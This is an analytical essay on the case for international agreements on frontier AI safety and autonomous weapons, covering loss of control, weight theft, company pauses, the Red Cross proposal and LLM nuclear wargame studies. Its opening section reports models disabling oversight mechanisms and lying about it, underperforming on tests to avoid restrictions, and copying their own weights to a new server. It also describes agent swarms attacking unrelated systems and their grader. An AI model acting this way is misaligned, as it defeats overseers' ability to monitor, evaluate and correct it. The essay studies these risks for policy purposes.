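Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining it is extremely difficult or impossible. According to Bengio and colleagues, this can happen only if a system is able to undermine oversight, tends to use that ability, and has been deployed where it can reach something important, such as a power grid or a cloud computing account.

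Laboratory studies have produced early signs of the first two. When researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", some disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. Other models scored lower than usual on ability tests after researchers told them that a high score would lead to restrictions. Models have also become better at recognising when they are being tested, which is a problem for any agreement that relies on tests. In one study, researchers told a model that certain files were its own code and weights, and the model copied them to a new server. But models could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computers, and they lost track of long tasks, although the length of task they could handle had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

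Bengio and colleagues concluded that the systems of 2025 could not cause a loss of control. They report that experts disagree deeply about future systems. Some consider human extinction plausible, while others think that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch the problem in time.

In 2026 some of this behaviour appeared outside the laboratory. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) describes what he calls the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, without being asked to, and tried to break into the program that graded their work. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but Amodei fears that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.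 Amodei heads Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI, but he also reports similar, less severe incidents at his own company.

The need for international action is clearest when an AI system has to be shut down. If the system were running on rented or hijacked machines in twenty countries, authorities in all twenty would have to act quickly to stop it. Copies could keep running in any country that lacked the staff or the will to shut them down. This is a good argument for agreeing in advance on whom to call and who may shut down which machines. It supports a limit on training only if people doubt that a shutdown would work.

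### Weights that spread

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer refuse requests, block users or withdraw the model, as it could when the model ran only on its own servers. Other people can remove the safeguards and run the model on their own machines, where nobody monitors its use. Bengio and colleagues state these points without qualification, but they also see significant benefits in open-weight models, especially for researchers and companies with little money.

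The gap between leading and following developers determines how long one country's safeguards can last. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Many Chinese developers publish their weights, so if an American company builds a model that is dangerous without safeguards, a comparable one may be free to download about a year later. Neither the US Congress nor the Chinese government can prevent the other country's developers from releasing such a model. Defenders can still use the intervening year to repair software or stockpile medicines.

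Model weights can be stolen. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but a thief needs only to copy a file. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a study for the American think tank RAND, identified 38 ways to attack the weights and concluded that protecting them from the most capable states would take years of further investment. A thief could use the model without its developer's safeguards, so the danger depends partly on the worst-protected laboratory with a frontier model, whichever country it is in.

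Theft of model weights makes a weaker case for a treaty than open release does. Companies can improve their security without waiting for anyone else, and neither the United States nor China is likely to stop spying on the other's laboratories. But theft does undermine the idea that a country can stay safe just by staying ahead, because a rival can catch up by copying the weights.

### Competition that punishes care

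*Pacing the Frontier*, signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies in July 2026, says that companies and countries are "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research, and that the world lacks the tools to slow down together. This is the two-state race game with companies added as players. A careful company may lose customers, investors and staff to a faster one.

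Amodei says that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the gap is three months, a developer that waits six weeks gives up nearly half its lead.

The evidence that caution puts AI companies at a competitive disadvantage is mixed, though. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic, which presents itself as the careful company, has had two consecutive profitable quarters, is preparing to go public and is beating OpenAI. Karpf uses this to argue against letting the industry police itself. Anthropic's success also suggests either that caution has so far hurt its business less than the argument about competition implies, or that the company has not been cautious enough for the harm to show.

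Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes an opposing force, which he calls a "race to the top". Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice attracted them, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that this happens but argues that Anthropic also draws its rivals into a faster race towards superintelligence. Recruitment can plausibly spread practices that are easy to adopt, such as publishing risk assessments, but it seems less likely to persuade a rival to wait six months.

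### What the pauses of 2026 achieved

Two companies voluntarily slowed their work on frontier models in the autumn of 2026. OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text and other data. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that its main purpose was to improve alignment and the security of the model's weights.

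Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that Anthropic's delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland's forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, made this estimate with a computer model of how AI systems gradually take over AI research and so speed up their own improvement. Many of the model's inputs are uncertain, so the range of possible delays is wide.

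The estimate is low because the group assumed that Anthropic's other research would continue. Staff can still test ideas on existing models during the six weeks, so the postponed run can start with better methods. The 42-day wait therefore gains about two and a half days, or 6% of its length.

A waiting period does much better in the same model. Under Amodei's proposal, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to help develop its successors, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) reports the effect on superintelligence, based on separate runs of the AI Futures Project's model.

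| Measure | What it postpones | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
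| 60-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months | Lifland |

A 14-day wait achieves more than a 42-day delay because it applies to each new model and holds back the help that AI gives to AI research. But researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse, and this limits the effect.

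Lifland thinks the two-to-three-day figure slightly understates the delay. The figure also measures only when dangerous capabilities arrive, so it excludes any improvement in security or alignment by then and any example the pause may set for other companies and governments. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, noted that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety, which could slow it more than the postponed run. Given all this, the pause may well have been worthwhile for Anthropic, but it still did very little to delay dangerous AI worldwide.

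### How far one government could go

A government can do more than a company because it can restrain all the developers in its jurisdiction at once. It can also act fast. According to *'All Together Now' in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon's 'Blip 3.0'* (Parekh, 2026), the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days in June 2026 and then restricted OpenAI's. Taking a model off sale is easier than slowing the research behind it, but the episode shows that the US government can intervene without a treaty.

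Foreign competition limits how long the United States can delay frontier AI development on its own. Amodei believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities would greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He also estimates that American models are usually no more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. By his estimates, a one-year delay would use up the whole American lead, and a two-year delay would put the United States behind.

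This calculation assumes that Chinese developers keep up their speed. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, expect them to slow down too, because they would have weaker American models to "distil" (train their own models on) and worse algorithms to steal. If American developers slow down by *D* months and Chinese developers by a fraction *k* of that, an American lead of *L* months shrinks by (1 − *k*)*D* and disappears when *D* = *L*/(1 − *k*). A lead of six to twelve months therefore allows a slowdown of the same length if *k* is zero. If *k* is one half, it allows a slowdown of twelve to twenty-four months, which is what Amodei wants. Nobody has measured *k*, but it probably falls as Chinese developers come to depend less on American work. Amodei would also try to lengthen the lead by keeping export controls on advanced chips.

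Lifland thinks it will take many years of work to learn, with high confidence, how to build a superintelligent system safely, and that no plausible lead would last that long. He therefore wants a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, followed by hard negotiation. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have American developers resume as slowly as they could without losing. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and the technology's benefits are so large.

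The claim that no state can solve the problem alone depends on how long the safety research will take. The United States might manage by itself if one year is enough, though it would lose most of its lead, but it could not if the research takes ten. The claim is stronger for every other country, since a government with no frontier developers has nothing to slow down. For misuse, the claim holds even for the United States, because an American slowdown would not stop foreign developers from eventually releasing models that attackers can use.

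### Who asks for what

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, with Geoffrey Hinton, the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao and others, called on companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They also called on governments to enforce national standards and reach international agreements. Bengio also chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, but that report makes no policy recommendations, and its Expert Advisory Panel endorses no particular approach.

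Bengio and Hinton also signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which more than 200 public figures launched in September 2025 during the UN General Assembly. The signatories urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 to prohibit certain AI behaviours and uses, with robust enforcement. The organisers' examples included systems that copy themselves without permission, AI control of nuclear weapons, and lethal autonomous weapons, so the campaign covered both frontier AI safety and autonomous weapons, which diplomats handle separately. As of early December 2026, governments had not reached such an agreement.

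The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow AI progress, in case the world needs them. One signatory added that this "works only if it is done internationally".

Amodei proposed three steps in September 2026. Companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, companies in democracies would agree, with their governments' help, on safety standards and limits on speed, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Parekh reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed within a day. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, which sells the chips AI developers use, had dissented two days earlier.

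The companies have not agreed on what to limit. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is on average as unsure as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options, so a lower score indicates a better model. Pachocki notes that scores are hard to compare between companies and do not reflect improvements made after pretraining. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, support the idea but warn that developers could cheat. For example, a model that never used the letter Z could score badly on ordinary text and still be extremely capable.

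Chinese officials and scientists also say the problem needs joint action. At Davos in January 2025, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang compared AI safety to the brakes that let a driver accelerate with confidence. The Chinese government has published a Global AI Governance Action Plan and proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Zeng, a Chinese researcher, and Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, led a study for the China-based World Internet Conference. They argue that individual countries struggle to constrain risks that none of them can escape, and they want a framework centred on the United Nations. Their argument rests partly on a count of AI incidents, which rose from about 400 in 2019 to over 7,900 in 2024. This rise is weak evidence of frontier risk, because AI use and press coverage also grew and many of the incidents concern matters such as privacy and transparency.

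Proponents of coordination agree that frontier AI safety is an international problem, but they differ so much on terms that this agreement achieves little. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh criticise export controls as zero-sum thinking that leaves less room for cooperation, whereas Amodei wants to keep the controls while coordinating with China. The Chinese proposals would give every UN member a voice, but Amodei wants democracies to coordinate among themselves as well as with China.

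### Are the worst harms too speculative?

Critics object that governments should not accept binding limits because of disasters that have never happened. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) take the possibility of extinction seriously but concede that many of the scenarios depend on capabilities nobody has demonstrated or on conditions that may never arise. They break the path to an irreversible catastrophe into separate steps, and evidence for one step is not evidence for the others. A dangerous AI process must have serious effects in the real world, the effects must spread widely, people must fail to stop them, a civilisation-scale catastrophe must follow, recovery must fail, and the result must be permanent.

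Sienicki and Sienicki don't assign probabilities to these six steps. Informed people disagree so much about the whole path because moderate differences at each step compound. If each step has a 50% chance of following from the one before, the whole path has a probability of 1.6%. If each has an 80% chance, the probability is 26%.

The objection is right about extinction, but smaller harms can also justify an agreement. Criminals already use AI in cyberattacks, and an epidemic that killed a million people would justify substantial cooperation even though humanity would recover. The objection has more force against the most restrictive proposals. A shared incident line or a rule on DNA screening would do little harm if the fears prove exaggerated. A long halt to frontier development could delay medical treatments and other benefits for years, so its supporters need to show that loss of control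 is reasonably likely.

Governments that act early may entrench measures that don't work, while those that wait for proof may leave people unprotected. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma." Amodei now supports slowing down AI development because current models misbehave in ways that researchers can study. He thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers. But negotiations take years, and if they begin only once the evidence is conclusive, they may finish too late.

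The same objection is much weaker against rules on autonomous weapons, because armies already own such weapons and the dispute is over how to use them.

### Could two governments settle it?

Most frontier developers are American or Chinese, so an agreement on the speed of frontier development largely doesn't need the other 190 or so governments. Two parties can bargain faster than a hundred, and a global forum gives many states without frontier developers a chance to delay an agreement. Amodei's and Lifland's proposals are in practice mainly for Washington and Beijing, and a global treaty without those two would slow almost nothing.

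A bilateral deal between the United States and China would cover less of AI development as training became cheaper. Bengio and colleagues already cite general-purpose language models from Canada, France, South Korea and Switzerland. These countries are not at the frontier, but their developers would have time to catch up if the United States and China held back for several years.

Other parts of the problem need more countries from the start. DNA suppliers operate in many places, cybercriminals can choose where to work, and a runaway system could run on computers anywhere. Countries that suffer the harm also have a claim to a say, whether or not they build models. A workable arrangement might therefore have the US and China limit the most capable models, while many more countries take part in screening, incident reporting and emergency shutdowns.

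An agreement between only the United States and China would do less to limit autonomous weapons than to limit frontier AI. Dozens of states can build or buy armed drones, and much of the software runs on cheap hardware, so most of the likely users would not be bound by the agreement.

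## The case for a treaty on autonomous weapons

Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons make five main arguments. They say that a machine should not decide to kill a person, that machines can't reliably apply the laws of war, and that nobody may be answerable for a machine's mistakes. They also fear that such weapons could turn a clash into a war before commanders can react, and that armed groups will get them cheaply. Each argument supports a different rule. Someone who objects only to machines killing people would accept an autonomous gun that shoots down missiles, but the same gun may worry someone who fears accidental wars. A state could also act on some of these arguments without other states, but not on all of them.

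### The evidence of use

Armed forces already use autonomous weapons such as Phalanx, and an operator can nearly always step in, according to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). There is less evidence about weapons that search for soldiers or vehicles on land.

The best-known case comes from Libya. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which reported on breaches of the arms embargo, wrote that forces allied to the Tripoli government pursued the retreating troops of the eastern commander Khalifa Haftar in 2020, and that combat drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had "hunted down and remotely engaged" them. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that dives onto its target. The panel added that the Kargu-2's programming allowed it to attack without a data link to an operator.

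This falls far short of proving that a machine chose to kill anyone. The panel's sentence covers several kinds of drone and describes what their programming allowed, but not which mode the operators used. Operators can also fly the Kargu-2 manually. Al-Monitor (2021) pointed out that the panel didn't specify whether anyone had died, and Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability* reports that the manufacturer denied the drone could strike autonomously. According to a press article reprinted in the ICRC's online casebook, Haftar's troops suffered "significant casualties", but the panel used those words about his side's air-defence systems.

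The evidence from Ukraine is much better, but most of it concerns drones that finish an attack a person has begun. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the American think tank CSIS, describes add-on software that Ukrainian companies are developing to recognise a target and steer the drone over the last stretch. According to the technology news site The Decoder, the study found that this guidance raises hit rates, but that no system on the Ukrainian battlefield could find, select and engage targets by itself. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War likewise found that drones with machine learning still needed an operator for tasks such as identifying the target.

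The technology has spread since then. Trench Art, a military news site, dates the large-scale use of AI targeting to 2025 for short-range drones and 2026 for longer-range strike drones. A developer for Ukraine's National Guard says that both sides already have full autonomy but don't use it widely (Euromaidan Press, *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*). President Zelenskyy has warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as 2027 (Kakissis 2026, *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*).

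In June 2026 New Scientist reported that Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a senior figure in Ukraine's defence industry, had described a test of autonomous drones from mid-2024. According to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), ten drones cut their communications near the town of Chasiv Yar, searched for targets with onboard AI, and killed Russian soldiers without human approval. The operators had set them to destroy anything in a given area, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026). Kokhanovskyy, who develops drones himself, is the only source for the claim, and the Ukrainian government hasn't confirmed it. The claim is plausible because the components exist, but one unconfirmed test is little evidence of how common such attacks are.

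*Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), a campaign briefing by Stop Killer Robots, cites Ukraine as a place where autonomous weapons have reached the battlefield. That may be true of a few weapons, but the ICRC and CCW definitions both exclude a drone that steers itself into a vehicle its pilot has marked. A treaty using those definitions would therefore not cover most of Ukraine's AI drones.

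### Should a machine decide to kill?

The moral objection to autonomous weapons applies however accurate they are. The ICRC (2022) objects that sensors, software and machine processes in effect replace human decisions about life and death. L'Osservatorio, an Italian research centre on civilian victims of war, divides the objection into loss of human agency, loss of human dignity and erosion of moral responsibility.

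A sniper who has a soldier in her sights can decide not to shoot, perhaps because he is carrying a wounded friend. If a drone kills him because his body heat matches a stored profile, nobody has considered whether this man should die. That is what people mean when they say that the weapon violates his dignity. The person who launched the drone may also feel less responsible for his death, because she did not choose to kill him.

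The argument from dignity supports a ban on weapons that target people, but gives no reason to restrict weapons that shoot at missiles. In 2023 the UN Secretary-General and the ICRC's president said that the autonomous targeting of humans crosses a moral line, according to Global Issues' *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems* (2023). That line is hard to draw consistently, because an autonomous missile that recognises a tank by its outline and strikes it also kills the crew, without anyone having considered their lives. Supporters can reply that a tank is at least unmistakably a weapon, but that reply concerns the risk of error more than dignity.

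The moral argument is mainly a reason for national restraint, because a government that accepts it can renounce autonomous weapons at once, whatever its rivals do, just as it can renounce torture. In the case for agreement on frontier AI, by contrast, one country's restraint loses much of its value if others carry on. A treaty could still help keep governments to their commitments in wartime. Ukraine bans fully autonomous final-stage targeting of people, yet its officials have discussed relaxing the rules with defence companies, Tom's Hardware reports.

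### Can it tell a fighter from a civilian?

A person's legal status can change within seconds and often depends on intentions. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. Nobody may attack him if he means to sell them for himself, but if he is taking them to help the enemy, he is a lawful target until he stops. Surrender is also hard to recognise. Belgium and France treat a white flag as surrender, while Canada and the United States treat it as an offer to talk. To a sensor, a soldier who puts down a rifle and raises his hands may look much like one preparing to fire.

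Small error rates can do great harm when civilians outnumber fighters. Suppose a drone searches a district of 1,000 people, of whom 20 are fighters. Its software recognises 95% of the fighters and mistakes only 2% of the civilians for fighters. It would pick out 19 fighters and about 20 civilians, so more than half its targets would be civilians. Because the harm depends on how many civilians are present, many proposals limit where a weapon may operate.

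Proportionality is also hard to judge, because the user must weigh civilian harm before knowing where the strike will fall. That harm includes foreseeable indirect effects, such as a hospital losing power. The ICRC accepts that a commander who sends several munitions against the radars of one air-defence network may judge each strike by what it contributes to disabling the network. Strikes on unrelated targets each need their own justification. The duty of precaution may require an army to use a weapon with a human operator if that is feasible and would spare civilians.

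Every army already owes these duties whatever its enemy does, so a government that doubts a weapon can be used lawfully can refuse to field it. Opponents of a treaty conclude that existing law is enough. The argument for common rules is that governments disagree about what the law requires of these weapons, and the people harmed by a lax interpretation usually live in another country. This is a fair reason for an agreement, but it would be more pressing if an army could comply only when others did.

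### Who answers for a mistake?

Small Wars Journal names four parties that could be blamed when an autonomous weapon kills the wrong people: the engineers, the manufacturer, the commander and the state. Each may have a defence. Suppose a commander activates a well-tested weapon within its approved limits, and it destroys a van with a family inside. War crimes generally require intent or at least recklessness. The commander showed neither, and the engineers did not know where the weapon would be used. There may be no crime, although the state may still owe compensation if the attack was unlawful.

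The ICRC insists that a person always makes the decision to launch and remains accountable for it. This principle works well for reckless launches, because a commander who activates a weapon without knowing what it might hit is at fault. It doesn't help with a rare failure that nobody could have foreseen. A drone operating without a data link may also leave no operator's log or video to use as evidence.

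National governments can provide most of the remedy by requiring weapons to record what they do, putting a named officer in charge of every activation, and paying victims. An international rule would matter mainly when the victims are foreigners and the attacker's government does not want to investigate.

### The Red Cross proposal

The ICRC has called for binding rules since 2021. It proposes to prohibit two kinds of autonomous weapon and restrict all the others.

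The first prohibition covers weapons whose effects a user can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The user must know what the sensors measure, which profile triggers a strike, and how the weapon may err or respond to enemy deception. A weapon can fail this test because of its design or the circumstances. For example, a drone that works reliably over open desert may be unpredictable in fog.

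How much this would ban depends on what the ICRC means by machine learning. In places it is concerned with software whose behaviour can change after activation, which few armies would mind giving up. Elsewhere it lists weapons that "incorporate machine learning" as likely to be unpredictable. Nearly all modern image recognition uses machine learning, even if the software doesn't change during the flight, so under the broader reading the ban could cover most drones that find targets by camera.

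The second prohibition covers weapons that target people directly. Stop Killer Robots wants the same ban and notes that the text under discussion in the CCW's expert group lacks one. All other autonomous weapons could attack only "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, radars and warships, not a hotel where troops happen to be staying. The ICRC would also limit where, how widely, how often and for how long they may strike. The table applies these rules to three weapons.

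| Proposed rule | Anti-missile battery | Drone that attacks vehicles on a road | Drone that hunts individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users can understand, predict and explain its effects | Usually yes, since few civilian objects fly like missiles | Depends on how well users know its recognition software | Doubtful, because human behaviour varies so much |
| It does not target people | Complies | Complies if it targets only the vehicles | Prohibited |
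| It attacks only military objectives by nature | Complies | Complies for tanks, but not for ordinary trucks | Already prohibited |
| Limits on duration, area and number of strikes | Easy for a fixed battery, though a large raid may need many shots | Needs a set stretch of road, a time limit and a maximum number of strikes | Already prohibited |
| No civilians or civilian objects present | Complies in the open sea, doubtful in a city | Fails if civilians use the road | Already prohibited |
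| A person can supervise it and switch it off, as far as feasible | Usually complies, with seconds to react | Needs a radio link, or else a way to destroy or disable itself | Already prohibited |

The rule about civilians creates a problem even for the missile-defence battery. A battery that protects a city operates among civilians, and debris may fall on them. Read strictly, the rule would forbid a fully autonomous mode in cities, where missile defence saves the most lives. Negotiators would probably need an exception for weapons that fire only at incoming munitions. A battery that also shoots at crewed aircraft doesn't break the ban on targeting people, because the ICRC counts fighter jets as military objects.

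The risk to civilians from the drone over the road depends largely on its target profile. A profile for one type of tank is fairly safe. But if soldiers have taken over civilian pickup trucks, a profile for those trucks would also match trucks carrying fleeing families. The drone is therefore not allowed to target pickup trucks, even if every truck on the road that morning happens to carry soldiers.

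The proposal would ban drones that hunt individuals, even in a desert where only enemy soldiers are present. It is less clear whether the ban would cover a drone sent after one named commander. Because a person chose the target, the drone may fall outside the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon, but its software must still determine whether it has found the right man.

### Escalation faster than commanders can follow

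Autonomous weapons can react faster than people, which is much of their appeal. When both sides have them, one machine's reaction can trigger the other's. Suppose two rival navies patrol the same strait. Software on one ship misclassifies a drone's sudden turn as an attack and fires, and the other ship's defences fire back. Within half a minute, both navies have lost sailors, although neither captain gave an order to fire.

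Small Wars Journal compares this to a "flash crash" on a stock exchange. On 6 May 2010 automated trading helped push American share prices down by about 9%. A five-second pause in trading on a Chicago exchange helped stop the fall, and prices recovered most of the loss within minutes. Two hostile armies would have to agree on such a pause beforehand, because nobody can impose one on them as an exchange can on its traders.

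This argument gives the strongest reason of the five for international rules. A state that keeps people in charge of its own weapons can still be hit when a neighbour's machine misfires, and it may lose the first exchange because people react more slowly than machines. Both sides face the danger, as they do with loss of control of frontier AI, so each has a selfish reason to want limits.

The Red Cross proposal would do little to prevent escalation. It is most permissive about attacks on warships and radars far from civilians, which could easily start a clash between major powers. Rules against escalation would require a human order for the first shot outside wartime, keep autonomous weapons away from a rival's forces, and provide a hotline for reporting malfunctions. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on similar rules for their ships and aircraft at sea in 1972.

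### What wargames show

No two armies have fought each other with large numbers of fully autonomous weapons, so researchers study escalation through wargames. RAND published one in 2020 in which human players commanded partly autonomous forces during a crisis in East Asia. The speed of those systems led to escalation the players had not intended. The game illustrates how this might happen, but a single game can't establish how often it would.

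More recent studies have language models play the leaders or advise them. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) summarises two from 2024. In one, which used wargames among invented countries, most models escalated suddenly and unpredictably, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. In the other, a game about a conflict between the United States and China, models could be more aggressive than national security experts.

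In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play opposing leaders in 21 nuclear crises. On each turn, both players moved at the same time. Each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and chose a public signal and a secret action, which didn't have to match. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model gave in or withdrew, and after a nuclear move the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time. GPT-5.2 lost all its open-ended games against the other models, mostly because it held back, but in games with a deadline it escalated sharply and won 75% of the time. Yet when it played a copy of itself, the two went 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling.

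Jensen and colleagues found much less nuclear use. They gave eight models 151 scenarios, varied the country and the wording, and asked each question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, a model chose one of five responses, from no escalation to nuclear use. Each model threatened or used nuclear weapons in between 8% and 23% of its answers, but chose actual use less than 2% of the time. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the crisis questions. The rate of nuclear threats or use was 31% for North Korea but 10% for the United States.

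Part of the gap between 95% and 2% comes from counting whole games in one study and individual choices in the other. Payne's games lasted almost 16 turns on average, so the two players made about 31 decisions per game. If each decision carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, nearly half the games would include it. The rest of the gap probably comes from the design of Payne's games. He gave the models a contest to win, and he gave some leaders a taste for risk and told them that the opportunity might not come again. Neither study put the same scenarios to human players, so neither shows that the models are more dangerous than people.

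These experiments are relevant mainly to advising leaders on choices such as whether to use diplomacy or a nuclear threat. A battlefield drone instead compares sensor readings with a profile and fires if they match, usually without a language model. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have also said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

The accidents in Payne's simulation bear more directly on autonomous weapons. With a small probability, the simulation replaced a player's action with a more violent one, and only that player knew it was an accident. An army whose machine fired by mistake would be in the same position. Strategic nuclear war broke out three times. In two of these cases, an accident escalated a lesser action chosen by GPT-5.2, though that action was already a wider nuclear campaign in one case and a final nuclear warning in the other.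 The accidents show how a malfunction can escalate a crisis that is already extreme. Since Payne set their frequency himself, they can't be used to estimate how often real weapons would malfunction.

### Cheap weapons for armed groups

Drones can kill at a distance without risk to the operator, and the Australian Army Research Centre argues that their low cost upsets the usual economics of war. Autonomy could make them more useful to armed groups, which have few trained pilots and often face jamming. Software is also easy to copy, so a group that obtained a targeting program could install it on any number of commercial drones. No government could recall it, just as nobody can recall an open-weight model. The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, has warned that such weapons could soon become widely accessible (Deen, 2026, *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*).

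The spread of autonomous weapons calls for international rules, because one careless exporter can undo the restraint of all the others. The rules would have to cover exports and components, because armed groups that already attack civilians are unlikely to obey limits on use. The Red Cross proposal mainly concerns design and use. Libya shows how hard even export rules are to enforce. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya listed Turkey's transfer of the Kargu-2 as a violation of a binding Security Council embargo. It also listed the transfer of a Harpy, without naming the state responsible. The weapons went to forces allied with a recognised government, so this is evidence of spread to civil wars more than to insurgents.

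### Human soldiers and older weapons

Critics object that all these arguments apply equally to human soldiers or to weapons that armies have used for decades. Soldiers do make terrible mistakes. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. If a machine made fewer mistakes than people at some task, the argument from distinction would favour using the machine for that task. The moral objection would still stand, but acting on it would then mean more deaths, and its supporters would have to say how many they would accept.

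Autonomous weapons also fail differently from soldiers. One tired soldier's error is usually not repeated by others, but ten thousand drones with the same software share its faults, and an enemy who learns how to fool one can fool them all. A soldier can also refuse an order to shoot prisoners. People take longer to decide, too, which sometimes helps. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, had a few minutes to consider a satellite warning of American missiles and correctly judged it a false alarm.

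Older weapons can also hit people whom nobody chose. A gunner who shells a crossroads doesn't know who will be there when the shell lands, but he has picked the crossroads, and the shell arrives within a minute or two. A drone that searches fifty square kilometres for six hours leaves far more to chance. The difference is one of degree. A drone confined to one field for ten minutes is not very different from a shell, and the proposed limits on time and area reflect this. The gap in responsibility also widens gradually. A missile with a faulty fuse can kill people without anyone being guilty, and such cases will become more common as machines choose more of the targets.

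The landmine is the closest comparison, and it supports the case for a treaty. States restricted mines in 1980, tightened the rules in 1996, and in 1997 a large majority banned mines that are set off by a person. They left anti-vehicle mines legal, and the ICRC proposes a similar distinction for autonomous weapons, with a ban on those that target people. Mines have killed and injured far fewer people since, but several major military powers never joined the ban, and Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have recently withdrawn because they fear Russia. The ICRC considers bans most successful when they come before a weapon reaches the battlefield, as with blinding lasers in 1995. If Kokhanovskyy's account is true, it is already too late to ban autonomous weapons that target people before they are used.

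The objection is strongest against the argument about armed groups, which can already buy rifles and piloted drones. Deen cites a Sudanese official's statement that a single drone attack in Sudan killed more than 150 people. Nothing in that account suggests that the drone chose its own target, and a treaty on autonomous weapons would not have covered a piloted drone.

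## The case for relying on national rules and existing law

Few governments that oppose new treaties argue that AI needs no rules. On autonomous weapons, opponents of a treaty argue that the laws of war already apply and that each state can make its own forces obey them. On frontier AI, the US government argues that American companies and institutions can handle the risks, and that international limits would mostly help rivals. The argument about weapons has more legal support, because armies already have a body of international law to obey and AI developers have almost none.

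### Law that covers every weapon

Humanitarian law regulates what attackers do to people, whatever technology they use. A commander who blows up a crowded market to kill one soldier breaks the same rule whether a pilot or a computer program steers the drone. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice said that this law applies to all weapons, including future ones.

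Russia makes this argument most strongly. At the CCW meeting of September 2026, according to the United Nations transcript, its delegate said that humanitarian law fully applies to weapons that use AI and that he saw no convincing case for further restrictions. Russia accepts that people must control these weapons but wants each state to decide how. The United States also starts from existing law, but its delegate said that the expert group needed more time to work out how that law applies and when a modified weapon needs a new review. India is more concerned that rules could stigmatise new technology or hold back legitimate research, and it reminded the meeting that countries face different threats. Israel has argued in earlier rounds that existing law is enough and that autonomy could help armies obey it.

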